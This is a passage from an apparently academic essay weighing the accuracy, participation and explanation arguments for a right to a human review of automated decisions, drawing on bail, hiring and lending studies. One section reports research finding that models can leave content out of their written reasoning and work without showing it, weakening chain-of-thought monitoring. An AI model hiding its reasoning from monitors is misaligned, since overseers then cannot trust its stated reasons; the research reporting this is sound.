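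Green also reports an exception. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that scores reports of possible child neglect, and an evaluation found that its staff overrode many of the tool's errors. One favourable case does not outweigh the rest, but it shows that human review can be useful. Moreover, most of the people Green discusses were making decisions with an algorithm's advice, not hearing an appeal from someone who could point to a particular mistake.

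### Deferring too much and too little

Human review can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form, in which people do not look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they look at it and follow the machine anyway. In an early simulator experiment, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine during an engine fire. Three-quarters did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. A 2023 study of mammograms found that wrong suggestions from software made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience.

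The distinction matters when designing a review procedure. An official who doesn't open the file may do better with more time and a smaller caseload. But if she reads the file, sees that it contradicts the software and still assumes the software is right, extra time will not help.

People also err by trusting algorithms too little. Jovchevski and colleagues note that psychologists have documented "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake reject its advice even though it outperforms them. Officials who hear appeals all day see little except alleged mistakes, so they seem likely to develop this aversion.

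Reviewers may also have an incentive to defer. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright thinks the recommendations may work by changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who releases a defendant against the recommendation presumably expects more blame if something goes wrong than one who follows it. A reviewer who knows the system's decision may feel the same pressure, in which case her agreement is poor evidence that the system was right.

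### Judges and risk scores

Some of the best evidence comes from bail decisions, because courts can later check whether a released defendant failed to appear or was arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research in *Man and Machine* and found mixed results when judges were compared with risk tools, and at most modest effects when judges received the tools' advice.

Errors in jailing decisions are hard to measure because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used cases that courts had assigned at random to judges of differing leniency. This let the researchers use defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have done. They calculated that following a machine-learning model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more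 people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. Judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as readily as those with a 48 per cent risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so high-risk defendants charged with minor offences tended to go free.

These gains come from a simulation in which the model replaces the judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied review more directly, by examining what happened when bail judges in one American city overrode an algorithm. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining ten per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

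The successful judges appear to have made better use of information that the algorithm did not have. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. The sample contained only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people, too few to support firm conclusions about their habits. The result shows that people can improve on an algorithm, but a right to a human decision does not guarantee a reviewer as good as those six. An agency could track its reviewers' records and assign appeals to those who do well, which would be a form of system-level oversight of the humans.

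In 2025, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court. The trial covered 1,891 cases, and judges received a score from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in some of them but not in others. When judges had the PSA's recommendation, they followed it about 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those in the cases without it. The PSA alone made more errors than the judges did without it, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who did not need it.

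The most likely reason this result differs from the Kleinberg study's is that the algorithms were different. The PSA adds up points for nine factors, with weights rounded to whole numbers so that officials can calculate the score easily, while Kleinberg and colleagues built a much more flexible model. Judges may be better than a crude score and worse than a good model. That would fit the worked example, in which a reviewer's value depends on the quality of the system under review.

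Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign that judges use risk scores as a shortcut. In Virginia, the influence of automated recommendations on sentencing declined over time. Automation bias is a danger for pilots, radiologists and perhaps junior officials, but experienced judges seem more prone to the opposite error, ignoring automated recommendations they should follow.

### Experiments on people working with AI

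Outside the courts, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone (Hedges' *g*), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements, the person made the final decision, as laws on human oversight typically require.

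The average combines gains and losses. The combination outperformed both people and the AI when people were better than the AI alone (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the software was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the software's help 69 per cent. At identifying birds in photographs, the software was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and people with the software's help 90 per cent. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

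If the pattern carries over to public decisions, giving a human the final say improves accuracy mainly where humans already made better decisions than software. This helps the defender of the right, because agencies sometimes automate to save money and time even when software is less accurate. In those cases, a human reviewer may recover some of the lost accuracy.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but fell short of the better of the two (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results included the comparison with AI alone. Combinations did better where people and AI handled separate parts of a task. AI agents found and coded the studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage,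 so individual figures may contain mistakes. The measures also mix accuracy with speed and creative quality, which makes this weaker evidence about welfare appeals than the sample size suggests.

An experiment on lie detection is closer to the reviewer's task, since an official hearing an appeal often has to decide whom to believe. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants who saw predictions from a model with 90 per cent accuracy were right 76 per cent of the time, so they would have done much better by accepting every prediction. Those who saw a weak model's predictions were right 57 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than the model alone. Telling participants each model's accuracy and confidence did not solve the problem. Participants wrongly rejected confident predictions that someone was lying, and a reviewer with the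 same tendency would grant too many unfounded appeals.

Reviewers can also undo what the designers of a system intended, even if they rarely intervene. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, consider an employment service that chooses an algorithm partly for its effects on society, such as lower unemployment among women. Their tests on a standard dataset showed that an official who changes only a limited number of recommendations can substantially alter those effects. Similarly, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, asked people to estimate test-takers' mathematics scores using an average for similar test-takers. When the software left out gender and gave a combined average for men and women, the participants' own mistaken assumptions went uncorrected,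 and they underestimated the women, who had done better than the men. This bias disappeared when participants saw separate averages for each sex.

### Facts the system lacks

Critics of Huq can object that much of this research leaves out what an appeal is meant to add, which is facts that the software did not have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish the recorded facts that a risk tool uses (*X*) from relevant facts that only the judge can see (*U*) and from noise (*ε*), such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. A human decision is more accurate than the tool's if the benefit of *U* is greater than the harm done by *ε* and by the judge's inconsistent handling of *X*. In many laboratory studies the participants see only *X*, so the results show only that people process the same facts less well than software does.

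Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion if necessary. One patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse a transfusion. A doctor who knows this should adjust the estimate, even if the program is very accurate for other patients.

Huq accepts that review could remove some errors by drawing on what only the applicant knows, but he gives two reasons to expect little from it. First, the law often fixes in advance which facts count, so other facts make no difference. Second, where an omitted fact does matter, the agency should add it to the system so that everyone benefits. The first reason holds for an applicant who is too young for a pension, but not for one whose date of birth the agency has recorded wrongly, because the decision is then wrong under the rule itself. Adding facts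 to the system works for common circumstances, such as a spell in hospital, but a form cannot list everything that might happen to someone.

An opponent could still propose that applicants send corrected information to the software for a new decision. For a wrong date of birth, this might be quicker and more reliable than asking an official. It would help less with unusual facts, because someone has to recognise that they are relevant before any rule can take account of them. Human review is most needed in these cases, but they also carry the greatest risk that a reviewer will make an unjustified exception.

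### Errors that repeat

A careless official harms the people whose files he handles, while a fault in a computer system can harm everyone in a country whose records share some feature, until somebody notices. Critics can argue that simple error rates don't capture this difference. Ten thousand scattered mistakes by different officials count the same as ten thousand identical mistakes by one program, but the people harmed by the program may have no other office to try.

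A successful appeal can also achieve more when the same error is repeated. Suppose that 300 of the 400 wrongful denials in the worked example come from one faulty data feed. If the official notices after twenty appeals that they share this problem, and the agency repairs the feed, it can correct all 300 denials, including those of people who never appealed. Otherwise, she would have corrected only 14 errors.

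Huq concludes the opposite, that the agency would do better to test its system than to look at complaints one at a time. He worries that individual corrections may even delay fixing the system by making its flaws tolerable. He allows that reviewing individual cases, alongside audits, might help diagnose wider problems.

Audits can use a random sample, whereas people who appeal are unrepresentative in the ways Huq describes. But auditors look for faults they have thought of. A complaint can reveal one that nobody expected, and the person complaining has a strong motive to find it. An agency that cares about accuracy therefore has reason to welcome complaints and study them for patterns. It doesn't follow that each complainant has a right to a human decision, since the agency could learn from the complaints without having an official decide each case again.

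### Reviewers set up to fail

Another reply is that reviewers often do badly because of the conditions under which they work. Crootof and colleagues call one common mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers have used to divide up tasks. A legislator notices that people are flexible and machines are consistent, adds a person to an automated process, and expects to get both strengths. The result may combine the person's slowness and bias with the machine's rigidity, because nobody has designed the process so that the two work well together.

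One example Crootof and colleagues give is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system let control of the steering pass from one station to another, and displayed the change in type so small that neither helmsman realised what had happened. The navy charged the captain with homicide, then installed a modified version of the system on other ships. Crootof and colleagues think regulators should try to improve the whole arrangement of people and machines before concluding that the people in it are useless, just as the collision was not an obvious reason to remove the helmsmen. They take no position on whether a human or a machine should make any given decision.

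This reply has force against Huq because his comparison is uneven. He compares a "well-designed" machine with the reviewers found in studies, many of whom were hurried and badly informed. Defenders of the right tend to compare a carelessly designed program with an attentive official. It would be fairer to compare the systems agencies actually use with the reviewers they actually employ, or the best systems with the best reviewers. Ordinary officials were evidently better than MIDAS, but even a good reviewer may find little to correct in a carefully tested system that makes few errors.

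A defender can respond by asking for a right to competent review, with enough time and information to do it properly. This right is better but more expensive, and Green doubts that the usual requirements would be enough. Judges, for example, already have the authority to override risk scores, and their overrides are often harmful. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results for a division of labour, which suggests having an official check whether the records are correct and belong to the applicant while the software applies the rule. That might reduce errors considerably, but many defenders of the right want the official to judge the case as a whole.

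### What error rates can settle

None of these studies measures how many reversals of contested automated refusals were right, judged by the applicants' true eligibility. That measurement is needed to settle the dispute and would be difficult to make, but an agency could have a panel of experts examine a random sample of appeals in great detail and compare the panel's findings with the reviewers' decisions.

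The evidence supports a fairly strong conclusion, though not the strongest one Huq draws. A general right based on accuracy needs review to reduce error reliably across all significant automated decisions, and the evidence gives no reason to believe that it does. But Huq also says that human review seems generally to increase net error, which goes too far. The bail trial, the experiments in which people were better than the software, and the Allegheny County evidence all suggest that review can reduce error for particular systems and reviewers. Where similar evidence exists for a specific kind of decision, accuracy could support a limited right to review. Such a right would be provisional, because better software could remove its justification.

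We cannot determine from this evidence whether people have an intrinsic claim to a human decision. Some of the studies compare decisions with an outcome or a correct answer, and others measure how decisions differ between judges or change with a machine's advice. An intrinsic claim does not depend on any of these results, so a trial would not count against it if review doubled the number of errors, or for it if review halved them.

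Error rates do affect how much harm would result from honouring an intrinsic claim to a human decision. If review adds 43 errors a month, as it does with the more credulous official in the example, a defender of the claim has to explain why applicants' interest in a human decision justifies the extra errors, some of which may affect people who never asked for review.

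## Being heard and being given reasons

A hearing may matter to people even if it makes decisions no more accurate. Suppose the bank's software has refused the loan applicant who missed a payment because she was in hospital. She may want to take part in the decision, to tell the bank about the hospital, and to know why it refused her. The bank could satisfy some of these interests and not others, since it could read her letter and never reply, or send her a full explanation without having let her say anything.

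None of these things obviously requires a human. A defender of the right has to show both that the bank owes the applicant one of them and that only a person can provide it.

### Taking part for its own sake

Some lawyers think people should take part in important decisions about them, whether or not it changes the result. Huq tests this idea against existing law, which he treats as a rough guide to how much weight people give an interest. The most promising example is the American criminal trial, where the law seems to protect participation for its own sake. Under the Sixth Amendment, a defendant may choose his own lawyer or represent himself, even if representing himself does him no good.

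Huq reads the cases differently. Because most defendants use a lawyer, he thinks the law mainly protects their choice of who speaks for them. A defendant who represents himself must follow formal rules that he probably does not understand, so he cannot participate however he likes. The law protects participation less outside the courtroom, where a legislature can change thousands of people's rights at once without giving any of them a hearing. Huq sees some reason to doubt that participation alone can support a right to a human decision if the law does not protect it in comparable settings and nobody seriously objects.

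This argument is weaker than it looks. Someone who sends a lawyer to court still takes part, and decides whether to plead guilty and whether to testify. The law may also be unjust. Until 1963, American states could try many poor defendants for serious crimes without giving them a lawyer, even though they needed one. Huq's method allows for this by counting only gaps in the law that nobody seriously objects to. But people do object to automated decisions that leave them out, which is partly why so many governments have adopted a right to a human decision.

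Huq admits that he may not have a complete answer to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan. In a 1998 article, Allan connected participation with people's moral responsibility as equal citizens, and held that the law's moral claim to their allegiance rests on it. Examples of what courts and legislatures actually do cannot refute a claim about what would make them legitimate. Huq says in a footnote that he has no full theory of legitimacy to set against Allan's, but that he does not find it compelling, as a general matter, that a state must involve each person in its deliberations to be legitimate.

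That reply is candid, but it leaves Allan's argument unanswered. Even so, the argument does not establish a general right, because people owe allegiance to states and not to banks or employers. It also needs a further premise to show that the decision-maker must be human, because a citizen who put her case to a machine would still have taken part in the proceedings. A defender might add that citizens can deliberate only with one another, so a machine cannot be the other party. That may be true, but it is a claim about respect and democratic authority, and someone who already accepts it hardly needs the argument from participation.

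### Rules and standards

The applicant's wish to tell the bank about the hospital is easier to justify, because the information might change the decision. Huq's reply depends on the difference between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is a rule, because it settles in advance that only the car's speed matters. A duty to drive reasonably is a standard. Rain, heavy traffic or a child near the kerb might be relevant, and nobody can list every relevant fact in advance.

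Huq doubts that new arguments can matter where software applies a rule. A driver whom a camera recorded at 58 miles per hour gains nothing by pointing out that the road was empty, because the legislature chose a rule to exclude that sort of argument. Huq thinks standards may leave little to say either. A court deciding on bail applies a standard when it asks whether the defendant is dangerous, but after hundreds or thousands of cases it may look at the same few facts every time. Huq expects these habits, which amount to sub-rules, to cover most of what people would raise on appeal. If they miss something important, he would add it to the system.

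Even when it applies a rule, the authority may have its facts wrong, as with the misrecorded date of birth. The driver can argue that the car was not hers, though software could settle that by checking the number plate in the photograph against the register.

The argument about sub-rules is less convincing. Suppose a court has found that every driver who crossed a solid white line was driving unreasonably, and the next driver crossed one to avoid hitting a child. The earlier cases do not settle whether she drove unreasonably. An agency that ignored the child because its software had no field for one would be replacing the legislature's standard with its own rule. English courts have long been aware of this danger. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, the House of Lords held that a ministry with discretion over grants could follow a general policy as long as it was willing to listen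 to anyone with something new to say.

Many of the decisions at issue apply standards, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a job or whether a family's hardship is exceptional. Huq's argument is a good one for fixed rules, such as pension ages and speed limits enforced by camera, but it doesn't remove the need for a hearing when a decision applies a standard.

Being heard still requires a listener, and in 2020 that nearly always meant a person, because most decision software took a fixed list of inputs and could not interpret a letter about a hospital stay. Language models can read such a letter. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that an earlier experiment had given to 31 American federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The model applied the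 precedent correctly and ignored the sympathetic details, which were legally irrelevant but had influenced the judges.

Opponents of the right can now reply that people can put their case to software in their own words, an argument Huq could barely have made. One simulated appeal is weak evidence for this reply, though models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o. Like the model, the students in the original study ignored the sympathetic details, so the experiment does not show a simple difference between people and machines. A defendant with a moving story and a weak legal case would do better before an experienced judge, but whether he is entitled to that advantage is a question about mercy.

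A defender could argue that being heard means being understood by someone, and that software understands nothing even if it responds to every point in the letter. This argument treats being understood as valuable in itself, apart from its effect on the decision. If the applicant's interest is that her hospital stay should change the decision when it ought to, it does not matter whether the reader understands her in any deeper sense.

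### Opaque officials and opaque machines

Anglo-American law has long valued reasons. An authority that explains itself treats the person affected as able to judge the explanation, and gives her something to dispute. Huq answers that officials often act without explaining themselves, as when the US Supreme Court declines cases, trial judges reject objections to evidence, and police officers stop people in the street. Legislatures pass statutes without agreeing on what parts of them mean. Huq thinks a state that had to give full reasons for everything could not perform its basic tasks.

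Some of these examples are weaker than they seem. When the Supreme Court declines a case, the losing party usually already has a judgment from a lower court. A police officer must be able to justify a stop if the person later challenges it, because the Fourth Amendment, as Huq notes, forbids stops on a "mere hunch". These practices are compatible with a duty to give reasons on request, which is all the loan applicant wants. Perhaps officials should also have to give reasons for any serious decision they can now make without ever explaining it.

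Huq also considers a narrower duty to have good grounds for coercion and for decisions about welfare. He argues that machine decisions can meet it because designers supplied the reasons when they chose the data and set the system's aims. Since the reasons are built into the code, nobody can easily invent new ones afterwards to suit a particular case. This is a good reply to someone who doubts that the bank's lending policy makes sense, but it is less useful to the applicant, who wants to know what in her file led to the refusal.

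Defenders of the right often assume that people, unlike machines, can explain their decisions, but Huq argues that human minds are opaque too. Scientists have no accepted theory of how the brain produces thought, and people regularly make decisions they cannot fully explain. A defendant with no legal training may find a criminal trial as baffling as any algorithm. People still manage to deal with one another because they are fairly good at guessing what others believe and can question them afterwards.

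Engineers also have ways to find out how a machine makes decisions. They can keep a tamper-evident record of what each part of a system did, rerun a decision with one fact changed, or choose a simpler model that people can follow. Companies may use trade secrecy to hide how their software works, but they also use employment contracts to stop staff from taking technical knowledge to competitors. Huq concludes that neither humans nor machines are reliably more opaque.

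The parity argument is a strong reply to the demand for a human decision. If an official's thinking would be as hard to uncover as the software's, the applicant gains no insight by having the official decide. But it is a poor reply to the demand for reasons. If two doctors both refuse to tell a patient what is wrong with her, one doctor's refusal does not excuse the other's. Even if people and machines share a fault, a separate argument is needed to show that the fault is acceptable.

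Ferreira argues in *Inscrutable processes* that a "division of deliberative labour" lets people achieve more than they could if they followed only advice they understood. A child who avoids the stove because her parents told her to is as safe from burns as one who understands heat, and patients depend on doctors in much the same way. On this view, people should judge an opaque process by its results.

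However, Ferreira concedes the important difference that people can, at least in principle, ask another person for reasons and discuss them, which is not feasible with the most complex algorithms. The people in the examples also share the aim of the advice they follow, as the child does not want to get burnt. The loan applicant, by contrast, wants money while the bank wants to avoid losses, so she has little reason to accept the refusal just because the software serves the bank well.

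### A right to explanation

Kate Vredenburgh gives a fuller account of why people need reasons in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. He cannot obey rules he does not know, and cannot show that anyone has made a mistake. Vredenburgh compares him to teachers in Washington, D.C., which introduced a model called IMPACT in 2009 to identify poor performers. Some teachers lost their jobs and could find nobody to explain why.

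Vredenburgh calls the interest at stake "informed self-advocacy", meaning the ability to influence the rules, plan around them, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. She thinks this interest is important enough to justify a right in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. In such institutions, a few people hold power over others' prospects, while knowledge of the rules is scattered among many officials. She includes private institutions if they distribute goods that people can hardly do without.

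The right entitles people to two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule behind a decision and the main reasons for it, which people need to contest the decision or argue for a different rule. A causal explanation identifies what generally causes the result they want, so they can plan. Neither has to describe what went on in the decision-maker's mind.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to explain why bare evidence is not enough. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal regulator. Most applicants do not have a parent with legal training, and would not know what the test was supposed to measure or why an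 employer thought it relevant.

Vredenburgh also has to show that explanations would not cost too much. A detailed account of each decision would be expensive and hard to understand, while a brief one might be useless. She proposes a high-level description of the rules, with free expert help in using it. For example, an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments assumed that people had earned their yearly income evenly throughout the year, so it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Anyone who knows the method can see the mistake without knowing how the software processed a particular file.

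None of this requires a human to decide. Software could apply the rules while the agency publishes them, gives its reasons and pays for the experts. The argument also applies to bureaucracies without computers, as Kafka's example suggests, so it cannot justify replacing machines with officials. Someone must be able to correct a decision after a successful challenge, which may support a right to contest. Even so, opponents of the right to a human decision can accept nearly everything Vredenburgh says.

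Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base a similar right on trust. People who give a company their data cannot foresee everything the company will do with it, so their consent is incomplete unless they have some assurance that the company will treat them properly. A company can help provide that assurance by being ready to explain afterwards how its system works and why the system reached a particular decision. The argument applies better to businesses than to public agencies, which often collect data without asking for consent.

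One of their examples shows how little human contact may achieve. In 2019 Jamie Hansson and her husband applied for Apple's new credit card. He received a credit limit twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. The couple could reach a customer service representative, but the representative blamed the algorithm and evidently did not have the explanation Hansson needed.

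### Reasons that help to contest a decision

An explanation may be true and easy to follow and still give the applicant no grounds for overturning the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, use a formal model to explain why. Let *y* be 1 if an applicant would repay the loan and 0 if she would not. The bank would like to lend only when *y* = 1, but it cannot observe *y* in advance. It therefore aims to lend when the probability of repayment given the facts about her, *p*(*x*), is above some threshold *τ*. The bank does not know this probability either. It relies on a model's estimate, *p̂*, and on its own record of the facts, *x̃*, which may contain mistakes. It actually lends when

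*p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*.

The applicant can object that she would have repaid, or that the true facts about her put her above the bank's own threshold. Either objection appeals to a standard the bank already accepts. If the bank estimates her chance of repaying at 88 per cent and requires 90, she might show that the bank recorded a debt she does not owe, and that without it her chance is 93 per cent.

Standard explanation software rarely provides evidence this good. One tool, LIME, estimates how small changes in each fact would affect the model's output. It might show that the applicant would have been more likely to get the loan if she had asked for more money, which suggests the model is flawed. But the model may be wrong about people who ask for larger loans and right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues show that such explanations, even combined with sound intuitions about lending, establish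 only that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case.

They identify three better kinds of evidence: incorrect data, disagreement about the applicant among equally good models, and relevant facts that the model ignored. Software can recalculate a score from corrected data and compare the predictions of several models, so a human has most to add when the model ignored a relevant fact, such as a hospital stay. In all three cases, the applicant depends on the bank to share information because she cannot build competing credit models herself.

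Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish explanations that help people obtain a different decision in future, which researchers call recourse, from those that help them contest the decision they have already received. This distinction explains why so many explanations disappoint. Telling a loan applicant "You would have got the loan if your income were $5,000 higher" is useful for recourse, but it does not help her discover that the bank has mixed up her debts with somebody else's.

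Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. The applicant could ask what would have happened if she had not missed the payment, and learn whether missing it changed the decision. This would give her some of what she might get from questioning an official. But she has to know what to ask, and critics of the right to explanation doubt that laypeople can interpret the answers without some knowledge of statistics and lending. Vredenburgh's free experts would help here.

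A language model could go further and discuss its decision with the applicant in ordinary English. But its stated reasons may have little to do with how it reached the decision. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. AISI researchers tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing down their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best.

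Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. The researchers had no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models improve, partly because better initial training lets them work out more without writing it down.

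These tests did not involve loans or benefits, but they weaken the idea that an agency can learn why a model made a decision by reading its stated reasons. An applicant who wants to know whether her refusal was justified can still check those reasons against the bank's rules and her own file, whatever the model did internally. But if she suspects that her sex counted against her, respectable reasons prove very little. The same is true when a prejudiced official is careful about what he puts in writing. In both cases the best evidence may come from comparing decisions about many men and women, which is a form of system-level oversight.

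### What people want from procedures

Surveys and experiments can help show whether people care about hearings and reasons only as a way to correct mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, recruited 1,919 American job seekers online and showed each of them eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems. For each pair, participants chose the system they would rather have evaluate them. The researchers varied six features at random, including who made the decision and whether the system wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. The table gives each feature's average effect on the chance that someone chose a system.

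| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
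| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Putting a human in charge affected choices about as much as wrongly rejecting 20 fewer of every 100 qualified applicants. The bias audit, the only system-level oversight offered, had the smallest effect. This is awkward for opponents of the right, who tend to recommend audits instead of individual review.

People seem to want an appeal for more than correcting mistakes. A qualified applicant is three times as likely to need one at a 30 per cent error rate as at 10 per cent, but the effect of offering an appeal stayed nearly constant across that range, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than three percentage points. The effect of human involvement did not rise either, going from 28.5 points at the lowest error rate to 23.9 at the highest.

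Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people may value procedure partly for its own sake, but they acknowledge other explanations. Participants may have doubted that appeals work well in a system that makes many mistakes, or assumed that an employer who offers appeals makes fewer mistakes than the description suggested. They may also have responded to each feature separately without working out how the two combine. Participants did not have to wait longer or pay for the extra procedure, and they were not representative of all job seekers.

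The earlier research that Wang and colleagues summarise has mixed results. In a 1990 experiment, people judged a procedure fairer if it let them speak, even when they spoke too late to change the decision. A 2018 study found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by amounts too small to improve them appreciably. But rejected borrowers in a 2022 study cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. In a 2023 study, adding a human supervisor to a description of automated lending did not make the lending seem fairer. Wang and colleagues suggest that people care more about who decides than about who supervises.

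Being heard may also make people more willing to obey the law. Huq cites work by the psychologist Tom Tyler that links this willingness to fair treatment by officials, though other researchers have since challenged the evidence. If the link is real, it gives governments a reason to offer hearings, but a person who would obey the law anyway may have just as strong a claim to one.

A strong, common preference for human decisions is some evidence that many people have an interest in them, but not that the interest is weighty enough to impose duties on others, as a right would. Many customers might prefer a bank adviser who shares their religion, but the bank has no duty to find them one. People can also have a right to something they don't want. A defendant who would happily skip his trial is still entitled to it.

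Preferences can also change. Huq suggests that what seems dehumanising now may seem sensible and mundane to the next generation. Such a change would undermine a right based on people's discomfort with machines, but not one based on their need to understand the rules and correct mistakes.

It is also unclear what the job seekers wanted from a human. Participants liked having the AI screen applicants first only three percentage points less than having a human make every decision. Yet no human would see the applications the AI rejected, so those applicants would get neither a hearing nor reasons from a person. Either the participants overlooked this, or they wanted a human in charge for some other reason.

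## Being judged as an individual

Suppose the bank lets the loan applicant explain her missed payment, takes her hospital stay into account and tells her exactly why it refused her. She may still complain that it judged her by what other people did. If the bank's model is accurate, a 12 per cent risk of default means that about 12 in every 100 borrowers with records like hers fail to repay, and she has no control over what those borrowers do.

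In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka says she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me", and objects to a system that would judge her by her postcode or her parents' actions. Courts have received similar warnings about their own tools. A sentencing report described in *Artificial Administration in Action* explains that COMPAS compares information about an offender with a similar group, and does not predict how likely that particular offender is to reoffend.

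Jorgensen's *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021) sets out the reasoning behind such scores. If a person has feature *G*, and a fraction *x* of other people with *G* also have feature *F*, then we should be about *x* confident that this person has *F*. Better data would change *x* but not the form of the inference, so the complaint applies even to an accurate and unbiased system.

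Susienka goes too far when she adds that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. If 99 parachutes from a batch of 100 have failed, nobody should jump with the last one. The complaint makes more sense as a moral objection, that a good reason to predict that someone will do something may be a bad reason to turn them down or punish them. Susienka connects it with recognition respect, the respect we owe anyone simply as a person, but people can make the complaint without sharing her view of dignity.

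### Whether people avoid generalising

Opponents of the right reply that people generalise too. Huq cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that even good judgement often depends on sound generalisations. A loan officer who excuses the missed payment because the applicant was in hospital assumes that people who miss a payment for that reason usually repay. If he had learned nothing from other borrowers, he couldn't tell what the facts about her meant for the loan.

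This parity argument is stronger than the one about opaque minds, because estimating whether a stranger will repay a loan always requires generalising. If generalising always wronged people, every lender would wrong every applicant.

Perhaps treating people as individuals only means being thorough. Huq borrows the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's idea that a decision-maker should use all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether or not it is statistical. A machine can do this, and may do it better than an official with ten minutes for each file. *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests* (2026) points out that risk tools combine fixed facts, such as age and criminal history, with changeable ones, such as employment and drug use, into a unique profile of each offender. Huq adds that machines aren't limited to group data and that humans don't automatically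 have access to personal evidence. An agency could supply its software with a claimant's own records and give its officials only averages.

But even when an applicant's profile is unique, the bank still has to judge her from other people's records. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, explain that adding facts about a person leaves fewer past cases that resemble theirs. Suppose the bank has records of 100,000 past borrowers. If it sorts them by ten yes-or-no facts, it gets 1,024 groups averaging about 98 people. If 12 people in the applicant's group defaulted, the true risk for such borrowers could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 19 per cent, so the bank cannot tell whether she is above its 10 per cent cut-off. With twenty facts there are more than a million groups, and most are empty. The bank's model can still produce a score, but only on the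 assumption that patterns among less similar borrowers also apply to her.

People should not always want more detail, either. Jorgensen reports that Lippert-Rasmussen also noted that personalised treatment can be worse, and can conflict with the general and equal application of the law. Huq gives the example of a military draft, which may be fairer if it applies to everyone alike. Jorgensen is troubled by an authority treating someone according to other people's actions instead of their own, and she concludes that personalisation is not the point.

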